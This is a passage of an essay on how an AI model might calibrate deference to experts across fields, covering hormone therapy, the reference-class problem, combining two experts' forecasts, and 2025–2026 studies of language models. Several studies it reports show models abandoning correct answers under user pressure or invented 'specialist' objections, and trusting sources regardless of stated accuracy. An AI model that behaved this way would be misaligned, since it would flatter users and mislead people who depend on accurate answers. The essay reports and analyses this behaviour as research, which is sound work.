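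On November 10, 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone therapy for menopause. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen taken alone, and suggested starting treatment within ten years of menopause or before age 60. The FDA had consulted a panel of experts it invited rather than its usual advisory committee, and critics complained that supporters of the treatment were overrepresented on the panel.

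The new label doesn't bring back the consensus of the 1990s. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list hormone therapy as a reversal because trials found it unsuitable for preventing chronic disease, and they cite a 2015 review that found no effect on deaths from all causes. The advice that changed in 2025 was for a different group of women, who take hormones for a different reason. If a 52-year-old woman asks about hot flushes, an assistant should say that hormones work well for them and that the risks at her age are small. It should tell a 68-year-old who wants to protect her heart that the trials don't support taking hormones for that purpose.

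This would be hard to count as one entry in a track record because it involves two claims. The claim about heart disease was official advice for about ten years before it failed. The claim that hormones were too dangerous for most women lasted longer and was partly wrong, even though it came from an excellent trial.

### Grade of evidence or field

The hormone advice came from mainstream medicine, which has a better reputation than nutrition. It failed because healthier people had chosen the treatment, which is the reason critics give for distrusting nutrition. Stadelmaier and colleagues also point to a comparison of trials and cohort studies across medicine that found an average ratio of 1.04, the same as their own for diet. This suggests that much of the difference between the fields may come from how often they can run good trials. If so, an assistant would do better to ask how strong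 the evidence for a claim is than which field it comes from. It could then trust a well-tested claim about diet more than a cardiology recommendation based on opinion.

The evidence for this is still limited. In the cardiology guidelines that Neuman and colleagues compared, the share of recommendations kept ranged from 15% to 94%. That spread is far wider than the one between levels of evidence, though the lowest figure comes from a very short guideline. Grading is also partly subjective. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, agreement between pairs of graders was only 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

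Comparing existing reversal rates can't settle the matter, because the fields differ in which claims get tested. A better study would list everything that guidelines in, say, cardiology, cancer, infectious disease and nutrition recommended in 2015. Researchers would draw a random sample from each field, with plenty of claims at every grade of evidence, and have people who didn't know the later results grade the evidence as it stood in 2015. They would then look for large trials published since, and pay for new trials of a random selection of the untested claims.

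They could use the results to test how well the field alone, the grade alone and both together predict which claims survived, comparing Brier scores on claims they hadn't used to fit the predictions. If adding the field didn't improve predictions once the grade was known, an assistant could ignore the field. If nutrition claims still failed more often than medical claims with the same grade, an assistant should discount them further, and the study would show roughly how much. Claims about long-term diet would be the hardest to test, since many people would not stick to an assigned diet for long enough.

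## Whether one rule can be applied consistently across fields

An assistant that judged claims only by the evidence, whatever the field, would still be more confident that people are causing global warming than that the economy will grow next year. A user who distrusts climate scientists may see this as favouritism. Whether it is depends on what the user means by consistency, because the word can refer to three separate demands.

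One way to be consistent is to use the same rule for every field. Doctors apply one rule to different patients when they prescribe a drug by body weight. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram adult gets 700 milligrams and a 20-kilogram child gets 200, but the difference doesn't mean the doctor favours adults. A rule that ties confidence to past accuracy and evidence will likewise produce more confidence in some fields than in others.

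Another way to be consistent is to give the same answer no matter who asks a question or how they word it. "Are people warming the planet?" and "Isn't global warming just natural?" are about the same fact, so the answers should agree, although the tone and the amount of detail can differ.

The last is *coherence*, which means the assistant's probabilities obey the laws of probability. If it puts the chance of a recession at 30%, it must put the chance of no recession at 70%.

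An assistant can give coherent probabilities and treat all users alike without applying the same rule across fields. For example, it could tell every user that there is a 2% chance that people are warming the planet and a 98% chance that they aren't. It couldn't have reached those numbers with a rule that also led it to conclude that smoking causes cancer.

### One rule and four questions

A single rule might require an assistant to check what type of claim the experts are making, how past claims of that type have fared, how good the evidence is, and how independently the experts reached their views. The table applies this rule to the questions about warming, stents, processed meat and recession. The last column and several of the entries it is based on are judgements.

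| Question | Type of claim and its record | Evidence | Independence | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are people causing global warming? | Explanation of past events; no known reversal of claims with such wide agreement | Tests of rival explanations against the temperature record | High: large international field with some dissent | Almost complete: state it as fact |
| Will a stent lengthen my life? | Average effect of a treatment; 93% of high-certainty results survived an update | Randomised trials with long follow-up | Fairly high: two separate trials | Strong, for patients like those in the trials |
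| Does processed meat cause cancer? | Effect of a food; few direct tests | Cohort studies | Moderate: many cohorts with similar weaknesses | Moderate: accept that it does, but be unsure how much |
| Will there be a recession next year? | Forecast a year ahead; missed 148 of 153 recessions | Little data yet on the year in question | Low: forecasts are nearly identical | Slight: start from the base rate |

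One could reasonably argue for more or less deference on the processed meat question, since the cancer agency's classification supports more and GRADE's low starting point for observational studies supports less. The two conflict less if we separate whether the effect exists from how large it is.

These levels of deference apply to individual questions rather than whole fields. For example, a recession warning made in October of the year it covers deserves strong deference.

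Two people could both follow the rule and still disagree, though, because it includes no method for combining the four checks. They also decide for themselves what counts as a claim of the same type, and this is the step where bias can most easily return.

### Which record counts

Suppose a user asks how far to trust a projection that their region will get less rain by 2050. If the assistant looks up "thirty-year global temperature projections", it finds that 14 of 17 matched observations once researchers adjusted for emissions, which gives a 79% chance of success under the formula for short records. If it looks up "climate science" and uses the review of 27 features of the changing climate, ten of which were clear successes, the same formula gives 38%. "Regional rainfall projections" would be the closest match, but that record is shorter and worse.

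Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a standard example. Of the 1,000 people who attended a rodeo, only ten paid. The crowd included ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we count him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

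In this example, the three records together show that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, nine other scouts and two other Canadians must have paid, which makes 11 people, but only ten paid. Combining overlapping records can therefore reveal more than choosing the best one, but scientific records rarely overlap so conveniently.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that no interpretation of probability avoids the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), writing about medical decisions, points out that even doctors who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief would have to decide which objective facts should constrain their beliefs about a patient. If a 74-year-old woman with diabetes asks about a stent, the assistant could use the trial results for all participants, for women, for people over 70 or for people with diabetes, and these may all differ.

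The choice of which class of past claims to count can greatly change a field's apparent success rate, even when everyone reports the numbers honestly. Suppose a field's claims are right 70% of the time, and someone can choose among five reasonable classes of ten past claims each. By chance alone, the best class will have a success rate of about 86% on average, and the worst about 53%. People can therefore choose the class that suits their opinion of the field and still say that they went by the record.

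One remedy is to choose the reference class before looking at the results. An assistant's developers could decide, for example, to use past claims about the same quantity, over a similar period and area, and to include less similar claims only when there are fewer than 20 cases. This removes the temptation to pick whichever class gives the preferred answer, but the developers can't foresee every question, and the class they chose may turn out to be a poor match.

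Another option is to average over several classes. For the rainfall projection, averaging 79% and 38% gives about 58%. Averaging protects against relying on one unlucky choice, but someone still has to choose which classes to include, and could pick flattering ones.

Developers could also publish the classes they use, and the assistant could mention its choice when it matters. It might tell the user that global temperature projections have done well, that regional ones have done worse, and that it has relied mainly on the regional ones. This wouldn't prevent bias, but critics could redo the calculation with a different class and show how much the answer changes. It seems best both to fix the class in advance and to publish it, because each step takes little effort and makes up for a weakness in the other.

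Roth and Tolbert think the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. They test a set of predictions by comparing the average prediction for a reference class with how often the event happened in that class. If two sets of predictions differ widely, the cases where they differ form a new class, and the outcomes in that class will count against at least one of them.

Suppose one assistant gives each of 500 regional projections a 79% chance of success and another gives each a 38% chance. These estimates are 41 points apart, so at least one must be off from the actual success rate by 20 points or more. If 225 of the projections (45%) succeed, the first assistant is 34 points too high and the second is 7 points too low. Developers could then correct both and repeat the test on many other classes of cases. Two assistants that have passed enough of these tests can no longer disagree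 widely about a large share of cases.

This approach suits an assistant, which answers far more questions than any human adviser. But it requires known outcomes, so it can help with forecasts for next year long before it can help with forecasts for 2100. Roth and Tolbert also accept that it doesn't settle single cases. It could make an assistant reliable for patients in general without showing which class the 74-year-old woman belongs in.

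### Following two groups of experts

Nutrition researchers and cardiologists both study saturated fat, so an assistant may need to follow two groups on one question. An obvious policy has three parts:

- If it knows only the nutrition researchers' probability, it adopts that.
- If it knows only the cardiologists' probability, it adopts that.
- If it knows both, it takes a weighted average.

Suppose a person plans to adopt either of two experts' probabilities if they learn only that one, and a weighted average of the two if they learn that the experts disagree. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proved that nobody can follow this policy with coherent probabilities unless they are certain that the two experts will agree.

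Suppose each group will say that the chance some diet works is either 1/3 or 2/3, and that the assistant weights them equally. It hears that the nutrition researchers say 1/3, and it thinks there is a 25% chance that the cardiologists will say 2/3. If the cardiologists also say 1/3, the assistant will believe 1/3. If they say 2/3, it will believe 1/2. Its belief before it hears from them has to be the average of these two, weighted by how likely each is:

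0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.375

To follow the policy, the assistant would therefore have to believe both 33.3% and 37.5%. The conflict disappears only if there is no chance that the cardiologists will say something different.

The general proof is short. Call the two experts' forecasts A and B, and write E for an average over everything that might happen. The policy implies that each forecast is the best guess of the other, so that someone who hears A = 0.4 should expect B to be 0.4 on average. It follows that E(AB) equals both E(A²) and E(B²), and therefore:

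E[(A − B)²] = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0

A squared difference can't be negative, so its average can be zero only if the two forecasts never differ.

Gallow suggested that the assistant could either rank the experts and let one overrule the other, or stop adopting an expert's number exactly when it has heard from only that expert. In practice, theரsecond option often requires only a small adjustment. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extended the theorem to every method that puts the combined belief somewhere between two differing forecasts, but also calculated how close someone can get to deferring to both experts. In one of their examples, the experts disagree only 4% of the time, and a listener who copies one exactly stays within 0.2 percentage points of the other. In another, the experts always disagree, and a listener who copies one is about 13 points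 away from the other.

An assistant can also avoid the theorem by not always averaging. In a blog post also titled *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Schwarz imagines two investigators who have examined different evidence about a crime and are each 80% sure that Jones did it. Someone who hears from both may reasonably be more than 80% sure. If that person started at even odds and the two sets of evidence were independent, multiplying 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 would give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the investigators had read the same file, the answer should stay at 80%. Wroński and Gyenis found that multiplying odds sometimes makes it possible to trust both experts, but sometimes rules out trusting an expert who could have been trusted under averaging.

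In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose a weaker principle than copying an expert's opinions exactly. Under their principle, *Total Trust*, a person who learns that an expert's estimate of a quantity is at least *t* should also estimate it to be at least *t*. They prove that this is equivalent to preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions rather than one's own. Unlike exact copying, Total Trust also works for experts who doubt their own expertise.

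The difference matters when experts are overconfident. Suppose a forecaster says 100%, 60%, 40% or 0% equally often. The event always follows a forecast of 100% and never follows 0%, but it happens half the time after 60% and half the time after 40%. Someone who hears 60% should therefore be only 50% sure. But someone who learns only that the forecast was 60% or higher should be 75% sure, so the forecaster passes the test for this event. A user who would otherwise guess 50% every time would do better to let the forecaster decide, even though the 60% and 40% forecasts are too confident.

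An assistant can sometimes place this weaker kind of trust in two experts at once. For example, a second forecaster might agree with the first on every 100% and 0%, but say 40% whenever the first says 60%, and vice versa. Averaging their forecasts gives 50% when they differ, which is exactly right, and both forecasters still pass. Trusting both works here because they agree on their most extreme forecasts. It fails in the diet example, because hearing 2/3 from one group would leave the assistant at only 62.5% once it allowed for what the other might say.

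Dorst and colleagues also discuss trusting someone on some questions and not others, as people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. An assistant could trust economists more about this quarter than about next year. Limiting its trust in this way would reduce how often it has to follow two groups at once, though questions like the one about saturated fat will remain.

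### Testing language models

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other without waiting for the outcomes. Suppose a model answers 60% when asked how likely a recession is, and 55% when asked how likely the economy is to avoid one. Someone who bet on both at those odds would pay $1.15 for two tickets, exactly one of which would pay $1, and would lose 15 cents whether or not a recession happened.

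Less obvious checks involve several questions. If a model gives a 40% chance that emissions stay high, and a 90% chance of a certain temperature rise if they do, its overall probability for that rise must be at least 36% to be consistent. Failing a check shows that at least one of the model's numbers is wrong, but passing shows much less. A model that gave every possible recession a 1% chance, and avoiding it a 99% chance, would still be coherent.

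In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of how models treat opposing political requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue first that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. It measures whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and how often the model refuses.

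Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% and 96% for two later Claude models. But Anthropic used its own model as the grader. When it had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only remarked that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the same pair. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

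Putting equal effort into both sides is a sensible standard for essays about health policy, but a poor one for questions of fact. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would score highly for even-handedness, but it would mislead readers who saw only the argument that they do. On a factual question, a model should reach the same conclusion whether it is asked if a claim is true or if it is false, and any probabilities it gives for the two answers should add up to 100%.

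In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether models give the same factual answer to different users. The study covers 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters). Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others asserted a common myth that the model should correct. The simulated user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

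Cheon expected that sceptical users might push the models towards false balance, but found that they did not in single answers. The main measure was how often an answer used phrases that assert the consensus. On climate, Llama's rate rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rose by 0.054, and Mistral's barely changed. Merely concerned users had almost no effect on any model, so scepticism in particular seems to have caused Llama's increase.

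Llama was less consistent on vaccines. Strong scepticism still made it assert the facts more often, by 0.049, but its rate when rebutting myths fell by 0.050, whereas for climate myths it had risen by 0.133. Qwen's answers about established facts changed by almost the same amount for vaccines as for climate, so not all models have this problem.

Llama's stronger climate answers may be appropriate, because a person who doubts something may need a firmer and fuller explanation than one who accepts it. The answers would be inconsistent only if the model's confidence had also risen, and counting phrases can't show that. The weaker answers on vaccine myths are harder to defend, because a sceptical user needs the correction more. But the change is small, and Cheon compared 18 combinations of model, subject and type of question, so it may partly reflect which myths were on the list.

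Longer conversations produced a different pattern. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate, Llama's average assertiveness score hardly changed, from 2.63 on the first turn to 2.54 on the last, but it fell by 0.38 on established facts and rose by 0.50 on myths. Mistral's answers, which had seemed unaffected by scepticism, became more assertive, while Qwen's became less so. This part of the study used few questions, so these numbers are rough.

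Cheon also used simple classifiers to tell from the models' internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but the best one for Mistral was right 72% of the time. Mistral may have given sceptics the same answer because it had hardly detected their scepticism, which would explain why its steadiness didn't last. The leading models are far larger than these three and may behave differently, but a test that uses one subject and one message per user could miss the same problems in them.

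### Whether a difference is earned

If an assistant trusts climate scientists more than economists, researchers could find out why by hiding the names of the fields. They would give the assistant a file on a claim from each field, describing the type of claim, the track record, the evidence and the independence of the experts without identifying the subject. Suppose the assistant rated the climate claim 85% likely to be true and the economic claim 55%, then changed its ratings to 95% and 45% when told the fields. The files would account for 30 points of the final 50-point gap, and the names for the other 20.

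The 20-point gap wouldn't have to come from political prejudice, since the model may know something relevant that the researchers left out. They could ask it what else it was relying on, add that to both files and run the test again. If the gap remained and the model had nothing more to add, prejudice would be the likelier explanation. The researchers could also repeat the questions with users who describe themselves as conservative or progressive. Neither description is evidence about the climate or the economy, so the model's numbers shouldn't change.

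If an assistant defers more to some fields because of their track records, its deference should also vary within each field, because track records do. An assistant that gave every climate claim about 95% confidence and every economic claim about 45% would be judging claims by their field and ignoring the track records within it.

The best evidence would be the assistant's calibration in each field. Suppose it gave an 80% chance to 200 climate claims and 200 economic claims that researchers could later check. If about 160 of each turned out true, its trust in both fields was justified at that level, even if it gave climate claims an 80% chance much more often. If only 130 of the climate claims and 180 of the economic ones were true, it trusted climate scientists too much and economists too little. Claims about 2100 can't be scored this way for decades, so for those, hiding the names may be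 the best test available.

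## How present models weigh experts, evidence and pressure from users

A model can follow a rule for deference only if it has the abilities the rule requires. To weight a consensus by its record, a model has to rely more on accurate sources than on inaccurate ones. To judge evidence directly, it has to interpret studies well and keep a correct answer when someone objects. Even to follow the experts, it needs their current views, which may have changed since most of its training text was written. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found weaknesses in all of these abilities, although many of the experiments used small models or fictional experts.

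### Giving up correct answers

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts. Each question came with a passage that nearly always contained the answer. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider. In some prompts they mentioned no other opinion. In others they told the model that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and in some of these they added that this assistant specialised in the subject. The other assistant gave no reasons.

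Reconsidering can correct mistakes or create them. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that the model then changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Accuracy rises only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

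b / h > a / (1 − a)

To improve its accuracy, a model that starts at 90% has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes correct ones. If it gives 90 correct answers and ten wrong ones, then changes 10% of the correct ones, it loses nine and has to fix nine of the ten wrong ones to break even.

The table shows what happened when the specialist disagreed. The last four models are newer, and Tang and Lin tested them on only 250 questions and with somewhat different prompts.

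| Model | First answers correct | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
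| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

All five models in the main test lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst because it gave up correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to beat its break-even ratio, but it changed only seven answers, four for the better and three for the worse. This is good evidence that it rarely gives in to pressure, but seven changes are very little evidence that it gives in when it should.

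The drop in accuracy also varied by subject. Across the five main models, it was 8.0 points on medical questions, 8.9 on contracts and 3.2 on scientific claims.

The specialist label explains only part of these losses. It raised the share of correct answers that GPT-4o mini abandoned from 10.0% to 16.9% and lowered its accuracy by about five points. But Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much whether the other assistant was anonymous or labelled a specialist, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with the label than without it. In a cleaner comparison, where anonymous and specialist assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, the label led three older models to change 4 to 6 more answers in every hundred and the four newer ones to change about two more.

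Telling models that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past had a small effect. The share of answers they changed rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points, and the rise was statistically clear for only two of the five models. Adding "but they may be wrong" often had a larger effect, and cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 7.8% to 1.4%. Yet this warning adds almost no information, since any expert may be wrong, whereas an assistant that weights experts by their records should consider past success. The prompt gave no figures for that success, which may partly explain its small effect.

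These losses don't show that deferring to real experts would make models less accurate. The invented specialist contradicted every answer, so it was right only on the 10% to 17% of questions the model had got wrong. Suppose a real expert is right 95% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 14 questions in 100, and the expert will be right on nine or ten of those. A single objection doesn't give a model enough information to distinguish between these two kinds of specialist.

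But the model did have the passage and could have reread it. Tang and Lin told three models to change an answer only if the passage itself supported the change. Harmful changes fell from 171 to 76, and helpful ones rose from 39 to 45. But when the other assistant gave an argument, the instruction clearly reduced harmful changes in only one of seven models.

### Matching trust to accuracy

A more exact way to test whether models weigh sources by their track record is to tell a model how accurate a source is and measure how much its answers change. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) used this method with small models and four-option questions. The researchers asked each question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and measured how often the model chose the hinted option.

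When one model, Qwen 3.5 2B, read that the user's dog thought an answer was correct, the answer's *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of its odds) rose by an average of 2.4. An increase of that size raises a 50% chance to about 92%. A professor's opinion raised the log-odds by 3.9.

Guo and colleagues then described a predictor that is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If C is the right answer, the predictor says C with probability *r*. If C is wrong, it says C with probability (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

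3r / (1 − r)

The ratio is 57 for a predictor that is right 95% of the time and about 0.16 for one that is right 5% of the time. The logarithms of these ratios are 4.04 and −1.85, so raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in another model, Gemma 4 E2B.

| Stated accuracy | Shift that the accuracy justifies | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
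|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

These models defer too much to bad sources, but not to good ones. Qwen moved by almost exactly the right amount for a source that was right 95% of the time, but it moved more than half as far for a source that did worse than guessing. Gemma gave bad sources too much weight and good ones too little.

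When a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0% suggested an option, Qwen chose that option 79% of the time, up from 49% with no hint, even though a suggestion from a source that is never right rules the option out. Both models could handle a plain negative: they moved away from an option when a professor thought it was wrong. They seem to have difficulty turning a number into a degree of trust.

Training may be part of the cause. Guo and colleagues built a tiny model for an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. The model learned to follow both but gave the informative source more weight. They couldn't check whether anything similar had happened to Qwen or Gemma.

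The models in this experiment have between two and four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, and larger models may handle stated accuracy much better. But the results show that a model can produce fluent answers without this skill, so a developer who wants an assistant to weight experts by their records needs to test for it.

### The pull of human experts

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared how four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, respond to answers from human experts and from other sources. The questions tested reading, reasoning and moral judgement. Before answering, a model read that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. That answer had a 50% chance of being right, regardless of the source.

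The models agreed with a wrong answer to a reading question 36.5% of the time when nine experts gave it, but only 16.0% of the time when nine language models did. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave the tested models opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their own answers. When they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. If the person was a friend instead, they usually moved towards the language model's answer.

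It is reasonable for a model to trust nine agreeing experts more than nine friends if it knows nothing else about them, and nobody had told these models that the experts were no more accurate than chance. The models' behaviour is hardest to defend on the reading questions, where they had the text. On the moral questions, it isn't obvious what kind of expertise would be relevant.

Larger groups were more persuasive, but the expert label mattered more than the number of people. The prompts didn't include any information on how independently the experts had reached their answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would discount nine experts who all copied the same source.

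### Users who dispute the evidence

An assistant also hears from users, who may object to what the experts say. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) used 770 claims from the US government's National Climate Assessments, which rate confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The researchers asked 19 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to give the same rating.

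A simulated user then pushed for a rating at the wrong end of the scale by stating a belief, questioning the correct rating, or saying that other researchers disagreed with it. Cheon had found that sceptical users didn't push small models towards false balance in single answers, but the users in this experiment demanded a specific wrong answer.

Many models changed correct answers under pressure from users. When the user cited other researchers and the model was given only the claim, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Two small Gemma models got every claim wrong.

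The scores before the pressure are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "high" would have scored 53.9%, the share of claims the authors had rated "high". The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 54.2% both with and without pressure. It may have answered "high" nearly every time rather than resisting the user.

Supplying evidence helped some models and made others easier to push. The figures below are for users who cited other researchers.

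| What the model could read | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 4.3% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| The claim and the evidence for it | 38.1% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| The same, plus research gaps | 35.8% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| The same, plus the authors' reasons for their rating | 58.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of research gaps leaves more room for the user's interpretation. If so, a developer who tells a model what scientists don't know should also tell it how confident they are overall. Doing so didn't fully solve the problem, because Gemma and Llama still got about half the claims wrong even though the authors' reasons often state or strongly hint at the correct rating.

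The test was artificial in ways that may exaggerate the effect. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the evidence first, and a rating of "high" or "medium" is easier to dispute than whether people are warming the planet. A model that changes a confidence rating under pressure might well keep its answer on the basic fact.

### Reaching the conclusions of expert reviews

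In the experiments on disagreement and user pressure, the researchers usually supplied the relevant evidence, but an assistant normally has to find it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SciConBench, which has more than 9,000 questions based on Cochrane reviews. An AI system searches the web and writes a paragraph, and a language model compares it with the review's conclusion.

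The score combines correctness and coverage. Suppose a system makes ten statements, and the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other three. Its correctness is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the paragraph covers four of the ten facts in the reviewers' conclusion, its coverage is 0.4. The overall score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.46.

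Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published too recently for the models to have seen them in training. They also ran the test with the Cochrane reviews filtered out of the search results. The best of the eight systems in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 when it could find the reviews and 0.337 when it couldn't. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the filter on.

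The same system did better when it could read the reviewers' conclusion than when it had to work one out from the studies, which is some evidence for following experts on medical questions. Jung writes in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the systems looked for the Cochrane reviews even when they were told not to. Looking up the reviews spoils a test of reasoning, but a patient would want an assistant to do it.

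Finding the review wasn't enough, though. Jung and colleagues also tested three products that people already use, without filtering anything.

| Product | Overall score (F1) | Answers with at least one statement that contradicts the review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, a service for doctors | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59.0% |

Some of the errors were serious, such as reversing the direction of a treatment's effect, though one contradiction in a long paragraph doesn't necessarily make the advice wrong. Jung and colleagues read 20 system logs and found that 18 showed mistakes in combining the evidence and six showed mistakes in finding or choosing sources. Some systems overstated evidence that the reviewers had called very uncertain.

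An assistant that does this leaves out the information that GRADE ratings are meant to convey, though the model may still have it internally. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the strength of the evidence can be read from models' internal activity, but not from the grades they state.

The scores probably understate how useful the answers are, because a true statement counts against a system if the review doesn't mention it. Two doctors who judged whether the review supported or contradicted a sample of statements agreed on only 69% of them. The reviewers' own conclusion scored 0.95, so a near-perfect score is possible, but nobody has measured what a second team of experts would score if they reviewed the same studies independently.

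### Advice that experts have abandoned

A model that reports expert advice accurately may still be giving old advice. *Behind the Magic*, an essay by the student Alex Knapp in Sensible Medicine, uses stents to explain how this can happen. For several years after the COURAGE trial first cast doubt on stents in 2007, most papers on the subject still favoured them.

Many search tools rank papers by how closely they match the question, whatever their quality or date. Suppose 95 older papers favour stents, five newer ones, including the best trial, don't, and all of them match equally well. A tool that retrieves 20 of them will return about 19 that favour stents and one that doesn't. If a model then goes by the majority, it will favour stents despite the best trial's findings.

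Knapp's essay makes an argument about how these tools work but does not test their answers, and stents are now an easy case because the later trials are so well known. The example also shows a limit of deference. An assistant that promised patients today that a stent would lengthen their lives would contradict the trials and most cardiologists. In 2008 it would have contradicted the trial but perhaps not most cardiologists, so deferring to them might not have corrected the error.

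Several studies have tested whether models keep up with new research. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed because of later studies. All eight scored higher against the old answers than against the new ones.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. The 87 medical cases include the routine use of beta-blockers after some heart attacks. Twelve models did very well on long-settled medical reversals but worse on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% of the recent ones right and Qwen2.5 7B got 61%.

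Searching for documents can make a model's answers less accurate. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly from memory, but after it read a single outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found that open models followed current documents at least 97% of the time, so the models' problem was telling current documents from old ones.

When Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the user's question, the answers barely changed. When the prompt included the date the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. A database that records when each guideline lapsed could therefore prevent many of these errors, but someone has to keep it up to date.

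Models can recognise that medical advice has changed and still give the new advice incorrectly or incompletely. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but it included everything important about the change in only 77.9%.

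Only a minority of the failures involved repeating the old advice. Qwen3 4B, which Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. More often it left out a condition, such as which patients the new advice applies to, or misstated the strength of the recommendation. It kept outdated content more often (10.7%) when the revision changed how strong or certain the advice was. An assistant could therefore correctly state that doctors recommend a treatment but omit that they have become less sure of it.

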